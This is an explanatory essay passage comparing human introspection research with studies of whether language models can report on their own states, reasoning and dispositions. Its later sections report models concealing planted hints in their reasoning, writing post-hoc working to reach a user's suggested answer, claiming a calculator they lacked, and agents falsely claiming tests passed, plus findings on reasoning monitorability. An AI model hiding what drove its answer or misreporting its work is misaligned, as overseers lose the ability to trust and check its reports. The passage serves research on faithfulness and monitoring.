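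Those later identifications also have a weakness, because students had long interviews only about switched choices. Once they learned that some photographs had been switched, they could easily guess that the one they had discussed for half an hour was among them. When the experimenters asked which faces were false, a student could answer, for example, "This was when you asked me a lot of questions." Long interviews about some unswitched choices would have shown how often students guessed.

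The same person also switched the cards and ran the interview. Petitmengin and colleagues argued that using two people would have changed the trick, and that they could check the recordings to make sure the interviewer hadn't suggested anything about the face. *Neurophenomenology revisited* describes a proposal for a stricter arrangement, a "double blind interview", in which a person briefly sees a crowded display and an interviewer who has not seen it tries to help them report more than the usual four or so items.

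That would be a cleaner test, but it would still test memory for something seen. To find out whether interviews reveal causes, an experimenter would have to control a cause. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment could be used for this. If shoppers who had a guided interview mentioned the stockings' position much more often than other shoppers, and did so only when position had affected their choice, they would have shown some access to the process.

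The 2013 experiment therefore weakens the case for choice blindness more than it weakens Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions about causes. It suggests that people often keep a usable memory of what they chose but don't consult it when somebody hands them a photograph and asks them to explain their choice. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, make a more cautious claim for first-person reports in general. They grant that one person's report may be flawed if a reader takes it as a complete and objective account of a cognitive process.

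### Remembering and disturbing

A guided interview depends on memory, and people partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it. Petitmengin and colleagues say that repeated recall makes the description reliable. Repetition can bring back forgotten detail, but it can also make a mistake feel familiar. A student who has pictured the moment of choice six times may struggle to tell the original from the fifth version. Some people who use the method accept much of this. *The lived experience of remembering a 'good' interview* treats putting an experience into words as an intervention, and describes the interview as re-enacting the experience without fully recovering it.

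Attention can also change an activity in progress. Agre's noticing kept altering his daily routines in small ways, which makes it harder to know how a routine ran before he noticed it. The beeper and the notebook avoid part of this problem because people start observing only after the event. After enough days with either, however, people may act while half expecting to report on what they do.

Some philosophers have tried to explain disagreements about experience in the same way. Perhaps everyone's thinking feels much alike until they examine it, but examining it makes an image appear for some people and not for others. Schwitzgebel points out that introspective reports would then be true of examined experience, but we would learn little from them about ordinary experience. It would also be hard to see why people still disagree when they report on an experience just after it has passed.

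### Errors that care does not remove

Schwitzgebel argues that people make gross mistakes about their experience even when they reflect on it calmly as it happens. He grants Nisbett and Wilson's point that people often don't know why they chose a pair of socks, but he thinks they can also be wrong about what it is like to look at the socks.

His best example is the clarity of vision. The eye picks up fine detail only in a central region about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's length, yet most people he asks say they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of desk. One can test the size of the region by staring straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side. The card has to be almost in the centre before most people can tell a jack from a queen.

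The test measures what people can see, so their experience might still contain detail that the brain has filled in, but Schwitzgebel doubts it. He suspects that people check whether the stapler looks clear, then the pen, and move their eyes each time without noticing, so everything they check looks clear. When they practise attending to things they are not looking at, most of them change their minds. He thinks their new judgement is right, and adds that if it is wrong, their later, careful introspection has misled them instead of their first attempt.

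Either way, sincere and patient people have made a large mistake about something in front of them all day. But if their second opinion is the better one, the example also shows what disciplined attention can do. They needed to know what mistake to look for, and they learned that from the science of the eye. Without that help, they might never have found it. Schwitzgebel considers training an interesting possibility, though he saw no robust scientific support for it when he wrote.

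Schwitzgebel also has a plausible explanation for people's confidence, which is that they rarely find out when they are wrong. Misjudging a distance can make someone walk into a door, but misdescribing a feeling usually has no such obvious consequence. Other people do sometimes notice the mistake. When Schwitzgebel's wife says he seems annoyed about doing the dishes, he sincerely looks for anger and finds none, yet he says she is usually right.

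This criticism applies most strongly to the beeper and the guided interview, where people describe experiences that nobody else can check. It applies less to Agre's notebook, which is mostly about visible things such as forks and sinks, and to thinking aloud, where others can check whether the person reached the correct answer, 888.

### Tests of meditators

Meditators may spend thousands of hours observing their own sensations and thoughts, so they are a natural group in which to look for benefits of training. Psychologists have mostly tested them on simple judgements with known answers. This makes the results easier to trust, but the tests don't cover how people explain their choices.

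In 2012, Kieran Fox and colleagues asked people with between 1 and 15,000 hours of meditation practice how sensitive different parts of their bodies were, and compared the answers with objective measures of touch. The more experienced meditators gave more accurate answers. Meditation may have improved their accuracy, or people who are good at noticing their bodies may be more likely to keep meditating.

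Experimenters can separate those explanations by training beginners. In 2014, Benjamin Baird and colleagues gave beginners a two-week meditation course. Afterwards, the meditators' confidence was a better guide to whether they had remembered something correctly, but not to whether they had seen something correctly. In 2019, Carlos Schmidt and colleagues found that people who practised observing their thoughts became no better at judging their own accuracy, and people who practised observing their bodies became worse.

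In 2008, Sahib Khalsa and colleagues tested experienced meditators from two traditions on a task that should have suited them, detecting their own heartbeat at rest. The meditators did no better than people who didn't meditate, but they found the task easier and rated their own performance more highly.

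## When does a machine's report about itself count as self-knowledge?

Language models learn from human self-description, so they can report fluently on themselves by imitation alone, using the same words they might use if they had access to their own internal states. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) gives such imitation as one reason why nobody has settled whether models can introspect.

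Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a likely case of imitation. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and explain its creative process. The explanation listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. They allowed that some of the other steps might be loosely true. For example, the explanation included choosing a simple rhyme scheme, and the rhymes in the opening lines would have influenced the later ones because the model processed its earlier text as it wrote. But they thought it far more plausible that the explanation imitated human writers. If so, it would have been much the same whatever had happened inside the model.

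### Guessing one's own temperature

For a better case, Comșa and Shanahan turned to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the most likely word rises to about 96%, so the model nearly always chooses it. At 1.5, the probabilities become 67%, 22% and 11%, so the model produces more surprising text.

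People have no sampling temperature, so a model can't answer a question about its own by copying what people say about themselves. It can't have learned the answer in training either, because whoever runs the model sets the temperature for each conversation. The network never receives the number. Temperature affects only the choice of each token, after the network has finished its calculation for that token, so it can influence a later report only through the text already generated.

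Comșa and Shanahan asked an older model, Gemini Pro 1.0, to estimate its temperature. It usually denied having one, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

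Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links it to that state or mechanism. Here the temperature affected the sentence, the model reasoned about the sentence, and the reasoning led to the answer. They chose these examples to illustrate the definition and did not measure how often the model was right. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* adds that the definition is plausible only if it specifies which causal processes qualify.

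Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report that she has a fever, and the fever caused the reading she relied on, but hardly anyone would call this introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, used this example to argue that Comșa and Shanahan's definition is too loose. They would call a process introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any method a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computing or less.

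They also repeated the temperature test on four newer models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, at settings from 0 to 2. They asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), sometimes specifying that it should be factual or crazy. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

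Song and colleagues then compared a model's judgement of its own sentence with that of a different model that saw the same request and sentence. The model that had written the sentence did no better, but neither model beat chance, so the comparison is weak evidence about privileged access. Two-thirds of the requests asked for either a factual or a crazy sentence, which pushed the models towards one answer regardless of temperature. Reports at chance level also fail Comșa and Shanahan's definition, because they aren't accurate. The thermometer example is the stronger objection, since it would apply even to a model that could judge its temperature perfectly from its own text.

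A model might in principle judge the temperature of its own sentence better than a different model could. As it reads the sentence back, it can compute the probability it would have given each word, and a run of improbable words suggests a high temperature. But another copy of the same model could do this from the same text. Comșa and Shanahan noticed a related problem. Any model can be given the transcript of another model's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies. To reduce this problem, they asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single response, but a second model could still make the judgement if given the sentence.

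### Stricter definitions

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its internal state must be correct.
- Grounding: the description must causally depend on the aspect of the state that it describes, so that a different state would have led to a correspondingly different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because training taught it to, and then the description isn't grounded.
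- Internality: the state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already produced. Researchers can push a model to dwell on one topic, and it may identify the topic after a few sentences, but only by reading them.
- Metacognitive representation: the description must come from an internal representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

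A model that judges its temperature from a sentence it wrote fails the internality condition. To explain the metacognitive representation condition, Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation would then make it produce "love". The sentence would be true, but the model would not have registered the thought before producing the word.

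Lindsey's experiments use concept injection, which adds the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because a push towards the word "love" does not by itself lead to the answer "yes". He concedes that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts all four conditions. The experimenters change activations at a known position without changing the visible text, so they can check whether the model names the right position and whether its answer changes when they alter a different one.

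In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) require only accuracy, which they call faithfulness, and grounding, which means that the report arises from the actual process it describes. If a model's decisions and its reports about those decisions have the same immediate cause inside the network, they take that as evidence of grounding. A model whose reports were accurate but ungrounded would be what they call a "correct confabulator". An accurate temperature judgement would satisfy the wording of their definition. In their experiment, however, they ask for the report in a separate conversation, where the model cannot read its earlier decisions.

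Other researchers start from what an observer could find out. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, wanted to know whether models can control their own activations, and needed a target that nobody could guess from the conversation. They say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can access the quantity because its internal states encode it, and an external observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. Their everyday example is hunger, which other people have to infer from someone's face, words or physiological measurements. *Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier study of models' predictions about their own behaviour, focuses on ruling out what a model could have learned or inferred from its training data.

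Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary but not enough. A report has privileged access if it depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. They also require second-order computation, in which the report comes from the model's representations of its other representations, such as a representation that its answer was a guess.

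Three examples show why they want both. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its activations to do so, as it does for everything, and nobody takes this as introspection. A network might also contain a rule that produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations passes a threshold. The rule might detect tampering very reliably without representing tampering at all. Finally, a model could predict its own answer to a question by working out the answer internally and reading off the part it needs. An observer may be unable to do the same, but the model has only answered the question, without representing how it answers.

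Singh and colleagues liken the difference to the one between an ordinary program and a reflective one, like those in Smith's 3-Lisp. They say they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, so they suggest looking for indirect signs. A representation of abnormal processing should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. If a supposed tampering detector also responds to large activations that nobody has tampered with, it is tracking the size of the activations rather than tampering.

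### Causal bypassing

To test whether a report is grounded in an internal state, researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes too. This test can mislead, because the intervention may lead to an accurate report by a route that does not pass through the state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*.

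For example, a model fine-tuned to take risks might then describe itself as risk-seeking. The training may have given it a preference for risk and, separately, stored the fact that it is risk-seeking. In that case, the model would go on reporting the preference even if the preference vanished. Similarly, a hint in a prompt might change a model's answer and also cause the model to mention the hint, without one effect causing the other. And injecting the pattern for "bread" might simply make a model talk about bread.

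People's explanations can have the same structure. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a stranger hits a woman, which causes her to dislike him and also gives her an obvious explanation for the dislike. An experimenter who compared women the stranger had hit with women he had not hit would find that both the dislike and the explanation depended on the blow. This would not show that any of the women had observed her dislike forming.

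To rule out a bypass, an experimenter needs an intervention that could plausibly produce an accurate report only through the state being reported. Morris and Plunkett thought Lindsey had found one. He injected concepts such as capital letters, which have nothing to do with the idea of an injection, so it was hard to see how they could directly cause a model to report an injection.

A reader disagreed in a comment on Morris and Plunkett's post, using the analogy of a playwright who stands to win $1,000 by working "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything. The playwright has the patient say yes so that the patient can then say he sees an aardvark. An injected concept might likewise make "yes" more likely because that answer creates an opening for the concept, without the model having detected anything. Morris and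 Plunkett added a note to the post conceding that the experiment might not avoid this problem.

According to a reply, Lindsey then changed the question so that a model that detected nothing could name any concept. A model could now mention a concept without saying "yes", and he got similar results. The reader accepted this as decent evidence but wanted more experiments. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) later adopted the term, but leaves open whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning.

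Bypassing matters most when a model is in an unfamiliar situation. Training can't teach a model how it will behave in every context, so a stored self-description may be wrong in a new one. A report that depends on the state itself is more likely to stay accurate, because it can change when the state does.

### Three invented reports

The definitions disagree about particular cases, as three imaginary models show.

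- Temperature: a model writes a wild sentence, reads it back and reports correctly that its temperature is high. It judges correctly at every other setting too.
- Caution: a model recommends a savings account over shares in three answers in a row, then reports that it is cautious. This is true, but the model reports it only because fine-tuning taught it that sentence, and would do so even if it were reckless.
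- Tampering: a researcher alters a model's activations without changing any text. The network contains the simple threshold rule, which makes the model report correctly that something has altered its activations.

| Whose criteria | Temperature | Caution | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No | No | Depends on the third party |
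| Aoki and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Lindsey | No: not internal | No: not grounded | No: no metacognitive representation |
| Singh and colleagues | No: no privileged access | No: meets neither condition | No: no second-order computation |

Aoki's observer sees only text, so it cannot detect the tampering. Song's third party might be an engineer who can read the activations and measure their size with no more computing than the network uses. Whether the model has an advantage then depends on what the third party can access.

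The same tampering report, word for word, would meet Lindsey's and Singh's criteria if the network also represented that something had altered its activations and based the report on that representation.

### How much should a definition demand?

The best argument for a looser definition is that people may not meet the stricter ones. Comșa and Shanahan point to theories that people understand themselves using the same abilities they use to understand others, as Carruthers holds for beliefs and decisions. If these theories are right, someone who realises from her own inner speech that she has decided to leave a party is doing something like what Gemini did with its sentence. Some self-knowledge also needs no privileged access. For example, Chapman learned that he had a habit of buying galangal by looking at bottles that any visitor could have counted.

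Unlike Gemini's sentence, inner speech can't be heard by anyone else, so a person who has to interpret herself may still have evidence that others lack. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could be in a similar position if it reasoned out of the user's sight. For example, it could answer a question several times, compare the answers, and, if they conflict, report that it is uncertain. Song and colleagues object that a third party could prompt the model and make the same kind of assessment. That is true, but a user who sees only one answer would still learn something from the report.

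The case for stricter definitions is mostly practical. Song and colleagues hope that introspection could let people check a model without relying on an outside evaluator. A report doesn't help with that if an evaluator could have produced it from the same text with no more computation. Such a report may still be useful, for instance as a warning. Lindsey gives the example of a model that notices from its own strange replies that a user has got round its safety training, though he doesn't count this as introspective awareness.

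Part of the dispute is about what "introspection" means. If it means access from within, without inference from behaviour, then a system that judges its temperature from a sentence it wrote is not introspecting. It is doing something closer to what Smith called reflection, which, if it were reliable, would still be a way for the system to learn something about itself.

The demand for second-order computation is harder to assess. Singh and colleagues apply it to the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own activations, and they accept that the interpretive kind of self-knowledge is easier to achieve. Its importance depends on what the report is for. A developer who needs a warning of tampering could rely on the threshold rule if it rarely gave false alarms, but the rule would be a poor reason to call the model aware of its own states.

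## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, looks like an account of the model's thinking, and many researchers treat it as one. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) disputes this view and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model.

A trace can also be part of the computation that produces the answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it start again at the first layer and build on that result. If it writes 148 and 740 while multiplying 37 by 24, it can read both numbers back when it adds them, and so can anyone reading the trace.

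Information can also reach the answer without appearing in the trace, because the model can still draw on the prompt directly through attention. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. It calls a trace sufficient if it determines the answer, and necessary if altering it changes the answer. A necessary trace can still omit information from the prompt that affected the answer.

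### Working on paper

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares a reasoning trace to a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning. On this view, a trace resembles the numbers someone jots down during a long multiplication. An onlooker can learn from those numbers only because the person is using them to work out the answer.

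A model may write out steps it doesn't need simply because training rewarded that kind of text, whereas people rarely do so unless a teacher wants to see their working. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research by Boppana and colleagues showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

A trace can also leave out what decided the answer. This is hard in a multiplication, because 148 and 740 add up to 888 whatever else influences the model. It is much easier when a model is deciding which of four drugs suits a patient, since the same considerations could support more than one choice.

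### Changing a written step

One way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to alter that reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the model then gave a wrong answer, it had probably relied on the altered step.

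The experiments mainly used Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small and old model. The inserted errors led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Without tampering, the model had answered 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% of these questions correctly, so the errors caused wrong answers more often on tasks the model found harder.

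This comparison varies both the difficulty of the problems and the kind of error, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the school problems and inserted false statements in the others. They then tested the missing combinations. False statements misled the model in 6.5% of cases on school problems, and changed numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic. Difficulty clearly mattered, but so did the kind of error, since false statements had misled the model in at most about a quarter of cases on the same hard arithmetic.

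A model that answers correctly after its trace has been tampered with may still be using the trace, just as someone who notices that 148 on her page has become 184 will correct it and keep using the page. Jia and Mu used another language model to try to separate cases where the model openly corrected the error from cases where it silently bypassed it. The share classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded the sorting model's instructions. The rate of wrong answers is a much firmer result because it did not depend on that wording.

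### Planted hints

To test whether a trace omits an influence on the answer, an experimenter has to know about that influence beforehand, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the position of the stockings. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing worked examples in which, for instance, the correct option was always (A). This pattern made the models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but their written reasoning didn't mention it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* criticises this line of research but accepts that Turpin's experiment rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the trace.

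Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted their design for 12 models whose weights are publicly available. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. The hint might be that a Stanford professor favours C, that C appears in an answer key attached to the question, or that someone obtained the answer from a database without permission.
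3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have another language model read the trace and judge whether it acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

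Young found higher rates of acknowledgement, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's. Young thought the difference might come from his more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement, or changes to the model since the earlier test.

The measured rate of disclosure depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young scored the same cases in two ways. One judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and by that standard models acknowledged a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. The other procedure, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", gave 97.3%. A model can mention a professor in passing without disclosing that the professor's opinion changed its answer. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often models disclose influences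 in general, and comparisons under a single standard are more useful. By the stricter standard, models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

Young also searched for words associated with each hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. He took this as a sign that models suppress what they have acknowledged. But the models only had to select an option, not explain what had influenced them, so a final answer could leave out the hint without any suppression.

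### What an omission means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an omission makes the trace incomplete but doesn't make the written steps false. In its experiments on small models, hints also came up more often when the experimenters sampled more traces for the same question, so the models were capable of mentioning them. This is little help to a user who sees only one trace, since that trace may leave the hint out.

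*Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that builds up as the model writes, mostly without the model mentioning it. Suppose a model is choosing between B and C, and a hint favours C. At each doubtful point, the hint makes the model slightly more likely to write a sentence that supports C. Each sentence may be reasonable and may influence the next, but the trace never mentions the hint. The same could be true of a shopper who praised the weave of the right-hand stockings. Researchers can look for this drift by restarting the model many times from different points in the trace and seeing where its likely answer changes.

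Mentioning the hint is not proof of a grounded report either, because of the risk of causal bypassing.

### When a model has to write it down

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that a model's written reasoning should reveal more when the model can follow a hint only by doing more computation than fits in a single pass, because it then has to write some of that computation down. They tested this on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the test on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026).

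Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly at least half the time. A simple hint gave a wrong answer in the data attached to the question. A complex hint gave an expression such as (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1, and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to option C.

When given simple hints, all eleven models chose the hinted option more often than they would have without the hint. The rate at which they followed a simple hint without acknowledging it, minus that baseline, ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, this rate dropped to around zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, though it had received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed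 complex hints fairly often, but it almost always wrote out the calculation.

These are the most recent results on current models, and they support Emmons's argument, but the comparison has weaknesses. A model may be less likely to act on a complex hint even after working it out, and Dhoot and colleagues could not rule this out. They also used different standards for the two kinds of hint. For a simple hint, the trace had to refer to the supplied answer or rely on it, while for a complex hint it only had to contain the calculation. Several AI companies also now show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning, which could leave out a hint that the full trace mentioned.

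Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. One type of complex hint required finding the remainder when a product such as 381 × 350 is divided by 4. A model could avoid most of the multiplication, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Writing out the reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on these problems by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A monitor that relies on one model needing to write out its reasoning may therefore fail on another.

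Models usually wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. They followed complex hints without showing the working in at most 30% of cases, whichever model and type of complex hint was tested. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing out the calculation a habit. If so, further training could undo it.

They saw a change of this kind in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model often described the conflict between its own answer and the hint. In one trace, it calculated the answer as C, noticed that the attached data gave B, and chose B while admitting that it didn't know why. After the next stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer. This looks more like human confabulation than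 omission, though the evidence comes from one model family.

Traces are better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model could not have reached it without them, but they may become less useful as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

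### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, a team at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers without writing out its working. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They used interpretability methods to trace the calculation through the network and found two paths running in parallel.

One path estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave about 92. The other path worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths produced 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

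The team also tested the table on another text, where the model was using the same 6 + 9 entry to predict a year ending in 5. When they replaced that entry with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

When they then asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the method children learn at school: adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to make 9. This was not the method the team had found. The explanation was partly right, since the model had used the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but nothing in the two paths corresponded to carrying the 1.

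The team thought the model had learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training had adjusted its weights until it produced correct sums, by whatever method worked. It had learned to explain addition by training on text in which people describe the school method. If so, the model was explaining itself from common knowledge, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people often do.

Studies of other models also describe unfamiliar ways of adding, none of which involves carrying. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a Llama model that splits a sum into smaller problems. For 6 + 8, it separately works out the remainders when the total is divided by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers. The first three remainders are 0, 4 and 4, and all the remainders together narrow the total down to 14. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized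 models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add by manipulating the positions of those points.

Claude's explanation came after its answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used that text to work out the answer, and the same sentence might have accurately described its steps. The sentence still wouldn't have shown how Claude got 15 from 6 + 9.

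The Anthropic team also looked at the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. The model did calculate the square root of 0.64 when a problem required it. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none and seemed to be guessing.

In a third version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the team changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written working changed to reach the new number. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps written to justify an answer that was already fixed.

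This example shows a limit of testing traces by altering them. The model presumably used the written 0.8 when it multiplied by 5, so changing that number would probably have changed the answer. The step could pass a test of whether the model used it and still give a false impression of where the number came from.

### An agent's log of its actions

Many models now take actions as well as answer questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model and a harness, the surrounding program that repeatedly lets the model reason, act and see the result. A harness can log the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and what happened next. The agent can then reread this log, as a person might reread a diary.

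Suppose a coding agent rereads its log and finds that it has run the same failing test nine times, changing one line each time. It may not have represented this habit anywhere while working, just as Chapman had no representation of his habit of buying galangal. Discovering the habit from the log is reflection, in Brian Cantwell Smith's sense, on an interactional process, and it lets the agent try something else. But an engineer with the same log can count the nine attempts equally well, so the agent has learned something useful about itself without privileged access.

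Developers can also use a log to catch a false self-report. If an agent claims that its code passed every test, but the log shows that it never ran them, they can reject the claim without looking inside the network. They can compare a reasoning trace with later actions in the same way. Anthropic says that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reflection of what the model does next. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and it concerns whether the reasoning matches the model's later actions. A model can announce an action and carry it out without revealing why it chose it.

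Another copy of the same model could learn just as much from the log as the agent that wrote it. The same is true when a model judges its temperature from a sentence it wrote.

The agent may also misread the log if somebody has altered it, or if it contains another agent's work. In the experiment by Jia and Mu, the model continued from steps it had not written, and on the harder reasoning tasks this led to a wrong answer about four times in ten. The result shows that a model can build on someone else's error in what looks like its own working. They didn't check whether the model recognised the steps as foreign, so it may not have mistaken them for its own. An agent that relies on its log for self-knowledge needs a log that nobody, including the agent, can change without detection.

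## Does a model know its own dispositions better than an observer does?

A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in given circumstances, such as choosing the cheaper of two flats. An agent can have a disposition even if no record of its past actions would reveal it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed comparing a stockbroker's account of his own judgement with his account of a neighbour's judgement. Researchers can run stricter versions of this test on language models, because they can train a second model as the observer and give either model a disposition chosen in advance.

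### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2025), Felix Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their own answers. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would answer "Fuji" in a separate conversation, the correct prediction is "u". They also asked whether a reply would be an odd or even number, or whether the model would choose the option that made more money. The model had to predict without first writing out any reasoning.

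The comparison with an observer had four steps:

1. Record how Llama 3.1 70B answers a large set of requests, and fine-tune it on 30,000 questions about its own answers.
2. Fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number of questions about the answers of this trained Llama.
3. Ask both models to predict Llama's answers on tasks that neither training set included.
4. Repeat the experiment with the roles reversed.

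| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training didn't help the observer much, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Before any of this training, though, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly only 32.6% of the time, little better than always guessing the most common answer.

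The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how often they would give each answer. For example, if a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter is "a" 70% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model asked to predict that letter would assign "a" a 70% probability. In one test of this kind, training a model on its own answers cut the average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training on another model's answers cut it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so they couldn't have taught these frequencies directly.

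Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On new requests where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. If GPT-4o had relied on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have continued to match its old behaviour.

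They suspected that a model makes these predictions by working out its answer internally and then extracting the part it needs. If so, the model would learn what it would do, but not quite how or why, as in Chapman and Agre's account of imagination.

If this is the mechanism, prediction should fail when the answer is too long to work out in a single pass, and it did. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of their reply. They could predict short answers, but this has little practical use because anyone who wants to know what a model would say can run it.

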